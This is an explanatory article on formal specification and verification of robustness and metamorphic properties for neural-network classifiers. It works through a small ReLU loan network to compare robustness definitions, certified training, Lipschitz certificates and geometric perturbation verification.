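# Formal specification of robustness and metamorphic properties for machine-learning classifiers

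## What does it mean to specify a property of a classifier?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" or "cat" for a photograph, or "accept" or "reject" for a loan application. Many classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on labelled examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a requirement. The requirement must first be written as a formula, called a specification. A trained classifier doesn't come with one, so somebody has to decide which properties to state.

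Much of the interest in such formulas goes back to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that even very accurate image classifiers can give a different answer after pixel changes that people cannot see. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks cannot learn to resist such changes from data alone, because the requirement covers inputs that no dataset contains.

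### How a classifier turns an input into an answer

The input is a vector, or list of numbers. For example, a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels becomes a list of 784 brightness values. The classifier computes one score per class from this list and returns the class with the highest score, a step usually called argmax. Ties need a rule, and in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) picks the lowest-numbered of the tied classes.

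Scores can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns scores s_1 to s_m into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax value of class i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + ... + e^(s_m))

Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it never changes the answer. The softmax value of the highest-scoring class is the classifier's confidence. For instance, scores of 2 and 1 give softmax values of 0.73 and 0.27, so the confidence is 0.73. This definition does not guarantee that answers with a confidence of 0.73 are right 73% of the time.

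In a neural network the scores come out of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use a network that is small enough to work out by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

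f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

Neither input is negative, so the first term is always x1 + x2. If x1 is at least x2, the second term is x1 − x2, and the total is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1. If x1 is smaller than x2, the second term is 0 and the total is x1 + x2. The two expressions agree where x1 = x2, so the function is continuous there, though its slope changes. Its values range from 0 to 2.

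We can turn f into a classifier with a threshold, returning "accept" if f exceeds 1 and "reject" otherwise. In terms of scores, "accept" gets f, "reject" gets a constant 1, and ties go to "reject". We can read x1 as a loan applicant's income and x2 as their savings, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Applicants whose income is at least as large as their savings get the loan when x1 is above 0.5, regardless of their savings. Everyone else gets it when income and savings add up to more than 1. The point (0.5, 0.5) lies on the boundary, with f = 1, so the classifier rejects it.

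### Why correctness has no formula

Bollig explains why the obvious requirement for an image classifier, that it label every image correctly, is no use to a verifier. A formula for this requirement would have to state, in terms of pixel values, when a picture shows a dog and when it shows a cat. Such a formula is extremely hard to write, and anyone who had one would probably no longer need the neural network.

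A labelled dataset can be written as a valid formula, such as "the answer on image 1 is dog, the answer on image 2 is cat" and so on, but this formula places no constraint on images outside the dataset. It is also unclear which other images a specification should cover. Most possible grids of pixels are noise that no camera will ever produce, so there is no reason to require any particular answer on them. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the set of realistic inputs usually has no precise mathematical definition, so people approximate it with small regions around the training examples.

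People can write down partial properties, which are conditions that any acceptable classifier would meet but that some bad ones would meet too. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, concerns a network that advises aircraft on how to avoid each other. One of its properties is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This rules out one answer that the engineers knew to be wrong in that situation, but it doesn't specify which way to turn.

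### Preconditions, postconditions and counterexamples

Most specifications have the same shape. A precondition P picks out the inputs that matter, a postcondition Q states what must hold for the outputs, and the property is

for all x: if P(x), then Q(f(x)).

A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition and whose output breaks the postcondition. One is enough to refute the property.

Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that should refuse a loan to anyone with no income. For the small network, the precondition is that income x1 = 0 and savings x2 is between 0 and 1, and the postcondition is f ≤ 1. The property holds because f equals x2 when x1 is 0, and x2 never exceeds 1. If the precondition is loosened to x1 ≤ 0.01, the property is false, because the classifier accepts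 an applicant at (0.01, 1), who has almost no income and the maximum savings, with f = 1.01. The formula does not determine whether the classifier *should* accept this applicant, which is a question about lending.

A verifier is a program that tries to settle such questions. It usually negates the property and searches for an input that satisfies "P and not Q". SAT ("satisfiable") means that it found one. UNSAT means that no such input exists, which proves the property. The names are easy to misread because UNSAT is the result that the property's author hopes for.

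Many preconditions take the form "x lies close to a given input", which requires a measure of distance. The L-infinity distance between two vectors is the largest difference in any single coordinate. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.6), the L-infinity distance is 0.1 and the L2 distance is about 0.14. The difference can be much larger in high dimensions. Changing all 784 pixels of an image by 0.01 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.01 and an L2 distance of 0.28. The inputs within L-infinity distance epsilon of a point form a square in two dimensions and a hypercube in more, while those within L2 distance epsilon form a disc or a ball. The most common property is local robustness, which requires the class to stay the same throughout such a set around one input.

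### Testing and proof

Testing runs the classifier on finitely many inputs. A proof covers every input that meets the precondition, and there are usually infinitely many.

Testing can miss counterexamples, as the false property above shows. Of all the points with x1 ≤ 0.01, only one in 200 is a counterexample, so a hundred tests at random points would all pass with a probability of about 61%. Real networks have hundreds of inputs, and nobody knows in advance where to look. Deliberate attacks do better than random points, but a weak attack can fail and make the network seem safer than it is. *Verification of Non-linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) gives this danger as the reason for formal verification.

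Testing can still refute many properties. Christakis and colleagues wrote 30 properties for models that handle tabular data, images, speech, hotel reviews and a simulated moon landing. They ran 5,000 test cases per property, repeated this with ten random seeds, and found violations of 24 properties. The other six may be true, or the tests may have missed counterexamples. The paper leaves proof for all inputs to future work.

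One way for a program to prove something about infinitely many inputs is to compute bounds. Athavale and colleagues do this for the small network over the whole square of inputs at once. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, where ReLU changes nothing. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, where ReLU bends, so the method replaces the bent line with a slightly wider band that contains it. This gives a range of 0 to 3 for f, while the real range is 0 to 2. The bound proves that f never exceeds 3 but not that it never exceeds 2.5, which is also true, so a verifier using only this bound would have to return "unknown" for the 2.5 limit.

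A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it always reaches a decision given enough time. The bounding method is sound but incomplete. Cutting the square along the line x1 = x2 would fix this here, because f is linear on each half and takes its largest value at a corner. For ReLU networks in general, Bollig shows that an algorithm can decide every property written in linear arithmetic. But the problem is NP-complete for the most popular networks and properties, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks of more than a few million neurons as still a challenge.

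A sound verification algorithm can still have an unsound implementation. In the field's 2026 annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a correct result earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. Eight of the thirteen tools still had at least one result that was wrong or lacked its counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such result, against 3,164 instances solved, while Agate, an early implementation, had 955. When two tools disagreed, the organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that claimed a violation, which is reasonable because anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it. An UNSAT answer, which claims that no counterexample exists, can't be checked this way, and the organisers name machine-checkable proofs of UNSAT as a longer-term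 goal. Even a bug-free verifier may assume exact arithmetic, whereas the deployed network rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks that exploit the order and precision of the machine's arithmetic and that misled every verifier tested.

### Properties of one run and of several

A single run of the model can expose a violation of "no income, no loan", because the property is false if the bank's model accepts even one applicant without income. Christakis and colleagues pair it with a rule that takes two runs to violate. If the bank refuses someone a loan and that person's income then falls, the bank should still refuse. Suppose the model accepts an applicant at (0.4, 0.9). This violates the rule only if the model also refuses somebody with the same savings and a higher income.

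Written out for applicants a = (a1, a2) and b = (b1, b2), the rule is

for all a, b: if b1 ≤ a1 and b2 = a2, then (f(a) ≤ 1 implies f(b) ≤ 1).

The precondition now relates two inputs, and the postcondition relates two outputs. The small network satisfies the rule because lowering x1 while x2 stays fixed cannot raise x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, and so cannot raise f. An applicant who was at or below the threshold therefore stays at or below it.

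A trace is the record of one run. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) explains that a deterministic network's input determines its whole trace. An ordinary property concerns one trace at a time, while a hyperproperty concerns several together. A k-safety property is one whose violation can be shown with k runs, so the first bank rule is a 1-safety property and the second is a 2-safety property. k can be larger. In the moon-landing simulation, Christakis and colleagues compare ten games from one starting position with ten from an easier one, for a total of 20 runs. Rules that link related inputs to related outputs are also called metamorphic relations, a term from software testing.

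A single run can reveal a violation of some robustness properties but not others. If the property covers only inputs near one given input, the reference answer is already known, so a run that gives a different answer violates the property. If it covers the whole input domain, there is no fixed reference answer. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) explains that the output for one input then cannot reveal a violation.

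### The 2018 survey and the quality of properties

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) collected the properties that researchers had been using, often without stating them as specifications. It sorted them by meaning, under eleven partly overlapping headings, and then by the number of traces involved.

| Heading | Typical requirement | Runs needed to see a violation |
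|---|---|---|
| System-level specification | A moving car always keeps a minimum distance from obstacles | Often one; security policies can need more |
| Input-output robustness | Small changes to the input do not change the answer | One around a fixed input, two for all inputs |
| Input-output relations | If the input meets P, the output meets Q | One |
| Semantic invariance | Moving a car within the picture does not affect its detection | Two |
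| Monotonicity | A higher income never hurts, all else being equal | Two |
| Fairness | Sensitive attributes do not influence the decision | Several, usually with probabilities |
| Distributional assumptions | Inputs come from the same distribution as the training data | Many |
| Coverage criteria | A test suite activates certain neurons | One or many |
| Temporal specifications | A network with memory behaves properly over time | One, of a whole sequence |
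| Learning algorithms | The training program does what it should | One, of the training program |
| Bridging system and component | Similar scenes, turned into images, get similar answers | Two, going by the formula |

In their survey, Seshia and colleagues observed that global robustness (robustness for all inputs), invariance and monotonicity are all 2-safety properties, and concluded that in theory they are not much harder to verify than ordinary properties. Global robustness has proved harder in practice. Eight years later, Athavale and colleagues reported that tools for local robustness could handle networks with thousands of neurons, while earlier tools for global robustness could handle tens at most and their own could handle up to 500.

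The survey begins by arguing that verification "is most meaningful when performed with high-quality formal specifications". It defines a formal specification as a mathematically rigorous description of desired behaviour that an algorithm can check. A reader can judge rigour and checkability from the formula alone, but must know what the classifier is for to judge whether the formula captures the desired behaviour. The survey finds robustness inadequate in this last respect because some misclassifications matter far more than others. Its example is an automatic emergency braking system. Nobody can define "obstacle" in terms of pixels, but it is easy to state the rule that the car must keep a minimum distance from obstacles. In the survey, this rule yields regions of the input space to search for counterexamples, but not a specification for the network itself.

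A property can also be true but capture little. Of the six properties that survived testing by Christakis and colleagues, four concerned features that almost never affected the models' output. One of these was that a higher instalment rate should not make a credit applicant more likely to get credit. The models satisfied this property because they barely used the instalment rate.

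## What does robustness around a single input say?

Local robustness requires a classifier to behave steadily near one given input, such as a photograph in a labelled dataset. The nearby inputs are usually those within distance epsilon, which form the epsilon-ball, although a property can also cover other changes, such as rotations. "Steadily" has at least four meanings in the literature, and a network can satisfy one and fail another.

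In the small loan network, every applicant within L-infinity distance 0.1 of income 0.8 and savings 0.2 has an income between 0.7 and 0.9 and savings between 0.1 and 0.3. Income exceeds savings for all of them, so f equals 2·x1 and lies between 1.4 and 1.8. This is above the threshold of 1, which proves that the network accepts them all.

The same calculation works for larger balls. With radius r, the lowest income is 0.8 − r, so the lowest value of f is 1.6 − 2r as long as r is at most 0.3. This exceeds 1 for every radius below 0.3, so the property holds for those radii. It fails at radius 0.3 because the ball then contains the applicant (0.5, 0.2), where f is exactly 1 and the tie goes to "reject".

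### Four definitions

*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares four definitions of robustness and traces each to a way of training networks. In the formulas below, x0 is the given input, y is its correct class and N(x) is the list of outputs for an input x. Single bars denote distance between inputs, and double bars denote distance between outputs.

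**Classification robustness** fixes the class:

for all x: if |x − x0| ≤ ε, then argmax N(x) = y.

This is the implicit goal of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images and keeps their labels.

**Strong classification robustness** puts a threshold η on the softmax value of the correct class:

for all x: if |x − x0| ≤ ε, then N(x)_y ≥ η.

This definition uses a softmax value instead of argmax so that it can be used in training. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a number called the loss, and each step is calculated from how small changes in the weights affect the loss. A softmax value changes smoothly as the weights change, but argmax jumps from one class to another, so it can't guide these adjustments. In the paper that introduced this definition, η is 0.52.

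**Standard robustness** limits how far the outputs may move:

for all x: if |x − x0| ≤ ε, then ||N(x) − N(x0)|| ≤ δ.

Casadio and colleagues associate it with adversarial training, in which the network learns from the most damaging changes that an attack can find.

**Lipschitz robustness** makes the limit proportional to the size of the change:

for all x: if |x − x0| ≤ ε, then ||N(x) − N(x0)|| ≤ L·|x − x0|.

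All four robustness properties hold for the applicant at (0.8, 0.2) with radius 0.1, given suitable parameters and "accept" as the correct class. The network accepts everyone in the ball, so classification robustness holds. The lowest softmax value of "accept" in the ball is 0.599, where f = 1.4, so strong classification robustness holds for η = 0.52 but not for η = 0.6. Within the ball, f differs from its value at the centre, 1.6, by at most 0.2, so standard robustness holds for any δ of at least 0.2. The change in f is never more than twice the input distance, so Lipschitz robustness holds for any L of at least 2.

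### Which definitions imply which

Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is above 0.5. Softmax values add up to 1, so when the correct class has more than half, every other class has less. The implication fails with a lower threshold. If the first class is correct, softmax values of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 satisfy η = 0.4, but the network picks the second class. The reverse implication fails too. A network whose values are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 throughout the ball always gives the right class but doesn't satisfy strong classification robustness with η = 0.52.

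Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies standard robustness with δ = εL, because every input in the ball is within ε of x0 and so L·|x − x0| is at most εL. The converse is false. Suppose a function of one number rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 0.5 at a distance of 0.05 on either side, then stays at 0.5. Around x0 = 0 with ε = 0.1, it satisfies standard robustness with δ = 0.5. It does not satisfy Lipschitz robustness with L = δ/ε = 5, because at distance 0.01 the function changes by 0.1 and the allowed change is only 0.05.

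Casadio and colleagues add that some models satisfy standard robustness but not Lipschitz robustness for any L. Such a model must be steeper near x0 than any straight line, for example because it jumps there. A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so some L always works for it, though that L may be too large to be useful. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, also points out that the local definition compares every input with x0 but never compares two other inputs with each other, so the function may still change abruptly away from x0.

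The two definitions based on the class do not imply the two based on output distance, or vice versa. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with a blurry handwritten digit that a network classifies as a 7 with a softmax value of 51%. If a small change to the image raises this value to 91%, the class stays the same but the output moves a lot, so classification robustness holds and standard robustness fails for any reasonable δ. If the change instead lowers the value to 49% and the answer becomes 9, classification robustness fails and standard robustness holds. The definitions tend to agree on images that the network classifies with high confidence.

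The agreement occurs because standard robustness implies a stable class when the margin is large enough. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) defines the margin as the highest score minus the second highest. If no score moves by more than δ, the highest score can fall by at most δ and any other score can rise by at most δ, so a margin above 2δ at x0 guarantees that the class stays the same.

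Wurm also shows that a verifier built for one definition can often check another. To check standard robustness with a tool for classification robustness, one builds a larger network that computes the difference between N(x) and N(x0) in each output, with both signs, and has an extra output fixed at δ. Standard robustness holds exactly when the extra output is the largest throughout the ball, counting ties in its favour. For ReLU networks and the L-infinity distance, Wurm proves that classification, standard and Lipschitz robustness are all co-NP-complete. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is therefore NP-complete in each case, and switching between the three definitions does not avoid this worst-case difficulty.

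### Networks that are stably wrong

The formula for classification robustness above requires the network to output the correct class for every input in the ball around x0. A common variant requires only that the network output the same class throughout the ball as it does at x0. Since the ball contains x0, the first version is equivalent to requiring both that the network classify x0 correctly and that its output class stay the same throughout the ball.

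Suppose that the applicant at (0.8, 0.2) failed to repay an earlier loan, so the label in the bank's data is "reject". The network's prediction is still stable for every radius below 0.3, but robustness defined by the true label fails even at radius 0 because the network misclassifies the applicant. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, use the true label. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, use the network's prediction and warn that a robustness proof for a confidently wrong model only guarantees that it stays wrong on nearby inputs.

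Casadio and colleagues prefer to measure robustness during training against the network's own output rather than the true label. Their loss is a weighted sum of an accuracy term and a robustness term. If the robustness term uses the true label, it penalises a network that is stable but wrong, and the weights no longer control accuracy and robustness separately. Using the network's own output doesn't work for strong classification robustness, because finding the predicted class requires the argmax that the definition was designed to avoid.

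Checking only that a network's answer stays the same around each input is a poor way to judge a finished classifier, because a network that rejects every applicant is stable at every radius. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and a verifier proves its answers stable on 70 of those and on 8 of the 10 it gets wrong. Its answers are provably stable on 78 images, but its certified accuracy is 70%.

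Requirements with true labels can also contradict each other. If the data label (0.45, 0.2) "reject" and (0.55, 0.2) "accept", and the radius is 0.1, then the applicant at (0.5, 0.2) belongs to both balls and would need both answers, so no classifier can satisfy both requirements. The small network does satisfy standard robustness at both points with δ = 0.2. Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding the class-based definitions partly because of such contradictions. But people who use a classifier mostly care about the class, and δ and L are hard to choose. They concede that it is unclear what it would mean for output probabilities to differ by no more than twice the distance between two images. Most later work on certification has kept the class-based definition.

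### Three ways to score a network

A robustness property either holds or fails at each input. Casadio and colleagues define three ways to turn it into a score for a whole dataset. Let P be the condition on the outputs in any of the four formulas.

- **Constraint satisfaction** is the share of inputs x0 for which P holds at every point of the ball.
- **Constraint security** is the share of inputs x0 for which a given attack fails to find a point that violates P.
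- **Constraint accuracy** is the average share of randomly chosen points in each ball that satisfy P.

The small network shows how much these measures can differ. At (0.8, 0.2) with radius 0.31, the ball includes applicants with incomes just below 0.5, whom the network rejects, so constraint satisfaction for this input is 0. An attack that follows the slope of f lowers the income as far as the ball allows and reaches (0.49, 0.2), where f = 0.98, so constraint security is also 0. But counterexamples make up only about 2% of the ball, so constraint accuracy is about 98%.

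Constraint satisfaction is the same for a ball with one counterexample as for a ball full of them. Meng and colleagues likewise note that worst-case verification in general leaves the proportion of compromised inputs unknown. Constraint security depends on the strength of the attack, but it can never be lower than constraint satisfaction, because an attack can't find a counterexample that doesn't exist. Constraint accuracy measures the effect of random changes but is barely affected by rare counterexamples. In their experiments, Casadio and colleagues found constraint accuracy of 100% for standard robustness and over 98% for strong classification robustness, and didn't pursue the measure further.

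### The experiment with Marabou

Casadio and colleagues trained small networks on two sets of grey-scale images to see what a verifier could confirm. Fashion-MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs, which they cropped to 48 by 48 pixels and reduced to ten classes. Each network had a hidden layer of 30 ReLU neurons and an output layer of ten. For each dataset, they trained one network normally and three with an extra loss term, one each for strong classification robustness, standard robustness and Lipschitz robustness. The verifier Marabou then checked 200 test images per dataset, with an L-infinity radius of 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. Marabou couldn't handle softmax, so the networks output scores limited to between −100 and 100.

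Marabou checked three properties. Lipschitz robustness held for none of the images on any of the eight networks. The table gives the percentage of images for which each of the other two held, with Fashion-MNIST first and GTSRB second.

| Property checked | Ordinary training | Trained for strong classification robustness | Trained for standard robustness | Trained for Lipschitz robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
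| Classification robustness | 1.5 / 0.5 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 3.0 | 34.0 / 4.5 |
| Standard robustness | 0.5 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 65.8 / 24.0 | 100.0 / 97.0 |

Training for the stronger property helped with the weaker one, as the Lipschitz-trained networks satisfied standard robustness on nearly all images. They also did best on classification robustness, which doesn't follow from the logical implications. The Fashion-MNIST network had 100% standard robustness but only 34% classification robustness. This can happen because δ = 10 guarantees a stable class only where the margin is above 20.

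The complete failure on Lipschitz robustness should also be interpreted with caution, because it reflects the choice of parameters as well as the difficulty of the property. With ε = 0.1 and L = 10, Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = 1, ten times stricter than the δ used to check standard robustness.

Casadio and colleagues also attacked larger versions of the networks, with 100 hidden neurons. Adversarial training gave the best protection against attacks on standard and strong classification robustness, followed by Lipschitz training. However, adversarial training resulted in lower accuracy than Lipschitz training. On GTSRB, test accuracy was 92.4% after ordinary training, 83.5% after adversarial training and 93.1% after Lipschitz training.

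Lipschitz robustness was still difficult to verify with Marabou in 2025. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, could not include the input distance |x − x0| in their formula, so they replaced the limit L·|x − x0| with the constant L/ε. They acknowledge that this condition is weaker, but the difference is very large. For ε = 0.01 and L = 0.01, Lipschitz robustness allows an output change of at most εL = 0.0001, while the formula they checked allows a change of 1. Their 100% success rate for these values is therefore weak evidence of Lipschitz robustness.

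### Training networks that a verifier can handle

Ordinary training does nothing to make a network easy to verify. Adversarial training does little more, because it reduces the loss at the worst points an attack has found, and worse points may exist. Certified training instead reduces an upper bound on the loss over the whole ball.

The usual way to get this limit is interval bound propagation, which carries a lowest and a highest possible value through each layer. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes the result as sound lower bounds on how far the correct class leads each of the others. For the applicant at (0.8, 0.2) and radius 0.1, x1 + x2 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and x1 − x2 lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Adding these gives a range of 1.2 to 2.0 for f, which is wider than the true range of 1.4 to 1.8 but still proves "accept". The range is too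 wide because the method treats the two terms as independent, although both contain the same income and savings. At radius r the computed lower bound on f is 1.6 − 4r, so the method can't prove "accept" from radius 0.15 onwards, which is half the true limit on the radius.

Training against interval bounds makes the bounds tighter but lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, so the best recent methods combine it with adversarial training. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train a teacher network adversarially. A second network learns to match the teacher's outputs, even on attacked inputs, while a second loss term keeps its interval bounds tight. They report the best certified accuracy to date on several benchmarks for ReLU networks. Matching the teacher's final scores rather than its internal features raised certified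 accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points.

These results mostly concern small radii. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) compares recent gains on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at an L-infinity radius of 2/255. That is about a thirteenth of the radius in the Marabou experiment, though the photographs are harder to classify. The comparison leaves out 8/255 because networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit have been the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at that radius.

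### Certificates from a known Lipschitz constant

If we know how fast a network's scores can change anywhere, we can calculate a safe radius from the scores at x0. For two classes and a single score g whose sign decides the answer, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) gives this radius as |g(x0)|/K, where K is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of g. In the loan network, g is f − 1, which is 0.6 at (0.8, 0.2). Its Lipschitz constant under the L-infinity distance is 2, so the formula gives a radius of 0.3, the same limit we found by hand.

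For several classes, Brau and colleagues compute the radius by dividing the margin by L times a factor that depends on which distance is used. The factor is 2 for L-infinity, since two scores can move towards each other, and the square root of 2 for L2. Computing the radius takes one run of the network and no search for counterexamples.

The constant is hard to estimate tightly. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a safe upper limit, but it is often far too high. In the loan network, each of the two layers can double the largest change, so the product is 4 and the radius shrinks to 0.15. In deep networks, the product can be so large that the radius is too small to be useful. Designers therefore build networks from layers with a constant of at most 1, often using matrices that preserve L2 lengths, and train them to produce large margins. Brau and colleagues show that a large margin isn't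 enough without a small constant. Near one CIFAR-10 image, the margin of an ordinary network fell from 10.2 to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07, whereas a network with a built-in limit on its constant had a certified radius of about 0.24.

Until recently, most such networks had at most 32 million parameters. Hu and colleagues scaled theirs to between one and two billion, and report an improvement of up to 8% in certified accuracy on the photograph collection ImageNet at an L2 radius of 1. This radius is small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 0.0026, less than one of the 255 steps of brightness, produces an L2 distance of 1.

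Doubling the CIFAR-10 training set also helps, adding about 5% to certified accuracy according to Brau and colleagues. They know of no transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks. This is because transformers rely on attention layers, which in their standard form have no finite Lipschitz constant.

The program that computes a certificate can also be wrong. A popular method for estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the constant too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a published certifier whose flaws led it to certify a model as robust on 98.42% of handwritten-digit test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, although attacks found more counterexamples within that radius than such a certificate allows.

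## Which changes to an input should the classifier ignore?

A robustness formula has the same form for any perturbation set, which is the set of changed inputs over which the class must stay the same. A proof covers only the inputs in that set. For example, a network may withstand every change of 0.01 in pixel values but still fail when the camera is tilted.

*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) separates three choices: which changed inputs are admissible, how far they may be from the original, and what change in the output counts as a failure. For an epsilon-ball, all images with valid pixel values are admissible, and the distance is L-infinity or L2. For rotation, only rotated copies of the original image are admissible, and the distance is the angle of rotation.

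### Balls and movements

A norm ball, such as an epsilon-ball under L-infinity or L2 distance, can be defined without knowing what the inputs mean. The L-infinity ball is easy to give to a verifier because it is just a lowest and highest value for each pixel. Norm balls are a reasonable model of noise that affects each pixel separately.

An L-infinity ball is a poor model of movement. Suppose an image shows a white line, one pixel wide, on a black background, with brightness from 0 to 1. Moving the line sideways by one pixel changes some pixels from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0, so the L-infinity distance between the two images is 1. A ball of radius 1 contains every possible image, so only a classifier that always gives the same answer is robust on it.

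The alternative is to describe the change by one or a few numbers, such as an angle, a shift or an amount of added brightness. To see the advantage, let x1 and x2 in the small network now be the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, with the same threshold of 1. The picture (0.4, 0.8) has f = 1.2, so the network accepts it. The network is robust at this picture only for L-infinity radii below 0.1, because the ball of radius 0.1 contains (0.3, 0.7), where f is exactly 1 and the tie goes to "reject".

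Now let the picture slide to the left by t pixels, where t is between 0 and 1 and black moves in from the right. Each new pixel is a weighted average of the two old pixels it now overlaps:

left pixel = (1 − t)·0.4 + t·0.8 = 0.4 + 0.4t

right pixel = (1 − t)·0.8 + t·0 = 0.8 − 0.8t

Substituting these into the network gives a function of t alone:

g(t) = ReLU(1.2 − 0.4t) + ReLU(−0.4 + 1.2t)

The value of g falls from 1.2 at t = 0 to about 1.07 at t = 1/3, then rises to 1.6 at t = 1. It stays above the threshold of 1, so the network accepts the picture at every shift up to a whole pixel. A norm ball can't show this, since a shift of one eighth of a pixel already changes the right pixel by 0.1. The lowest value lies between the two end points, so checking only those points would have missed any dip below 1.

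### From an angle to a query

The same substitution works for "the class is unchanged for every angle from −10 to 10 degrees".

1. Fix the image x0 and its class y. Write R(θ) for the copy of x0 rotated by the angle θ. The property is: for all θ, if −10 ≤ θ ≤ 10, then argmax N(R(θ)) = y.
2. To find the value of a pixel in the rotated image, rotate its position backwards by θ around the centre. This gives the place in the original image that the pixel should show.
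3. That place usually lies between pixels, so take a weighted average of the four around it. In bilinear interpolation, the usual method, the weight of an original pixel is (1 − horizontal distance) × (1 − vertical distance).
4. Place this calculation in front of the network. The pixels of x0 are now constants, so the combined function takes one number, θ, and returns the class scores.
5. Ask the verifier for an angle in the range at which some other class scores at least as high as y. If none exists, the property holds.

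The query is now about one angle instead of 784 pixel values. Splitting it also takes much less computation, because twenty queries of one degree each cover the whole range, whereas halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel ball produces 2^784 pieces.

A brightness change is simpler than a rotation because adding b to every pixel changes the image linearly in b, except at pixels that reach pure black or white. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights that depend on the width of the blur. Combining two changes, such as rotation and brightness, gives a query with two parameters, the angle and b.

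### Why rotated images are hard to bound

The difficulty is now in steps 2 and 3. For a pixel 10 places to the right of the centre, a backward rotation of 10 degrees lands 9.85 places across and 1.74 rows up or down. The pixel therefore takes its value from one pair of rows up to about 5.7 degrees, and from the next pair from there to 10 degrees. Within each range, its brightness is a sum of products of sines and cosines, and the slope can jump where the pair changes. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) describes the resulting constraint as highly nonconvex, so a search can't rely on moving steadily towards the worst angle.

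*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) calls the exact set of rotated images intractable to compute. Verifiers instead use a larger set that contains these images and is easier to describe. A proof for the larger set also covers the rotated images, but a counterexample may be an image that no rotation produces.

The two-pixel picture shows how this happens. For shifts t from 0 to 1, the left pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and the right pixel between 0 and 0.8. A verifier that keeps only these ranges must also consider the picture (0.4, 0), which the network rejects with f = 0.8. No shift produces that picture, because the left pixel is 0.4 only at t = 0 and the right pixel is 0 only at t = 1. If we cut the range of t into ten equal parts and compute pixel ranges for each, the lowest value of f across all ten is 1.04, and the proof succeeds.

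Semantify-NN, an early tool, adds the transformation to the network as extra layers so that ordinary norm-ball verifiers can handle it. According to *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025), the resulting bounds are often too loose to be informative. Cohen and colleagues say the bounds are loose because each sine, cosine, maximum and absolute value is approximated separately, and the errors add up.

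DeepG, another program, treats the whole transformation as one function of the angle and encloses each pixel's brightness between two straight lines. To get the lower line, it

- computes the rotated image at a sample of angles and fits a line that lies on or below all the sampled values;
- calculates a limit on how fast the gap between the true brightness and the line can change;
- lowers the line far enough to cover any dip between the samples.

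Suppose the line is 0.01 below the true brightness in the middle of a one-degree interval, and the gap can change by at most 0.04 per degree. No point in the interval is more than half a degree from the middle, so the gap is never less than 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01. Lowering the line by 0.01 makes it a valid lower bound for the whole interval. DeepG keeps splitting the interval that might contain the smallest gap until the remaining error is small enough.

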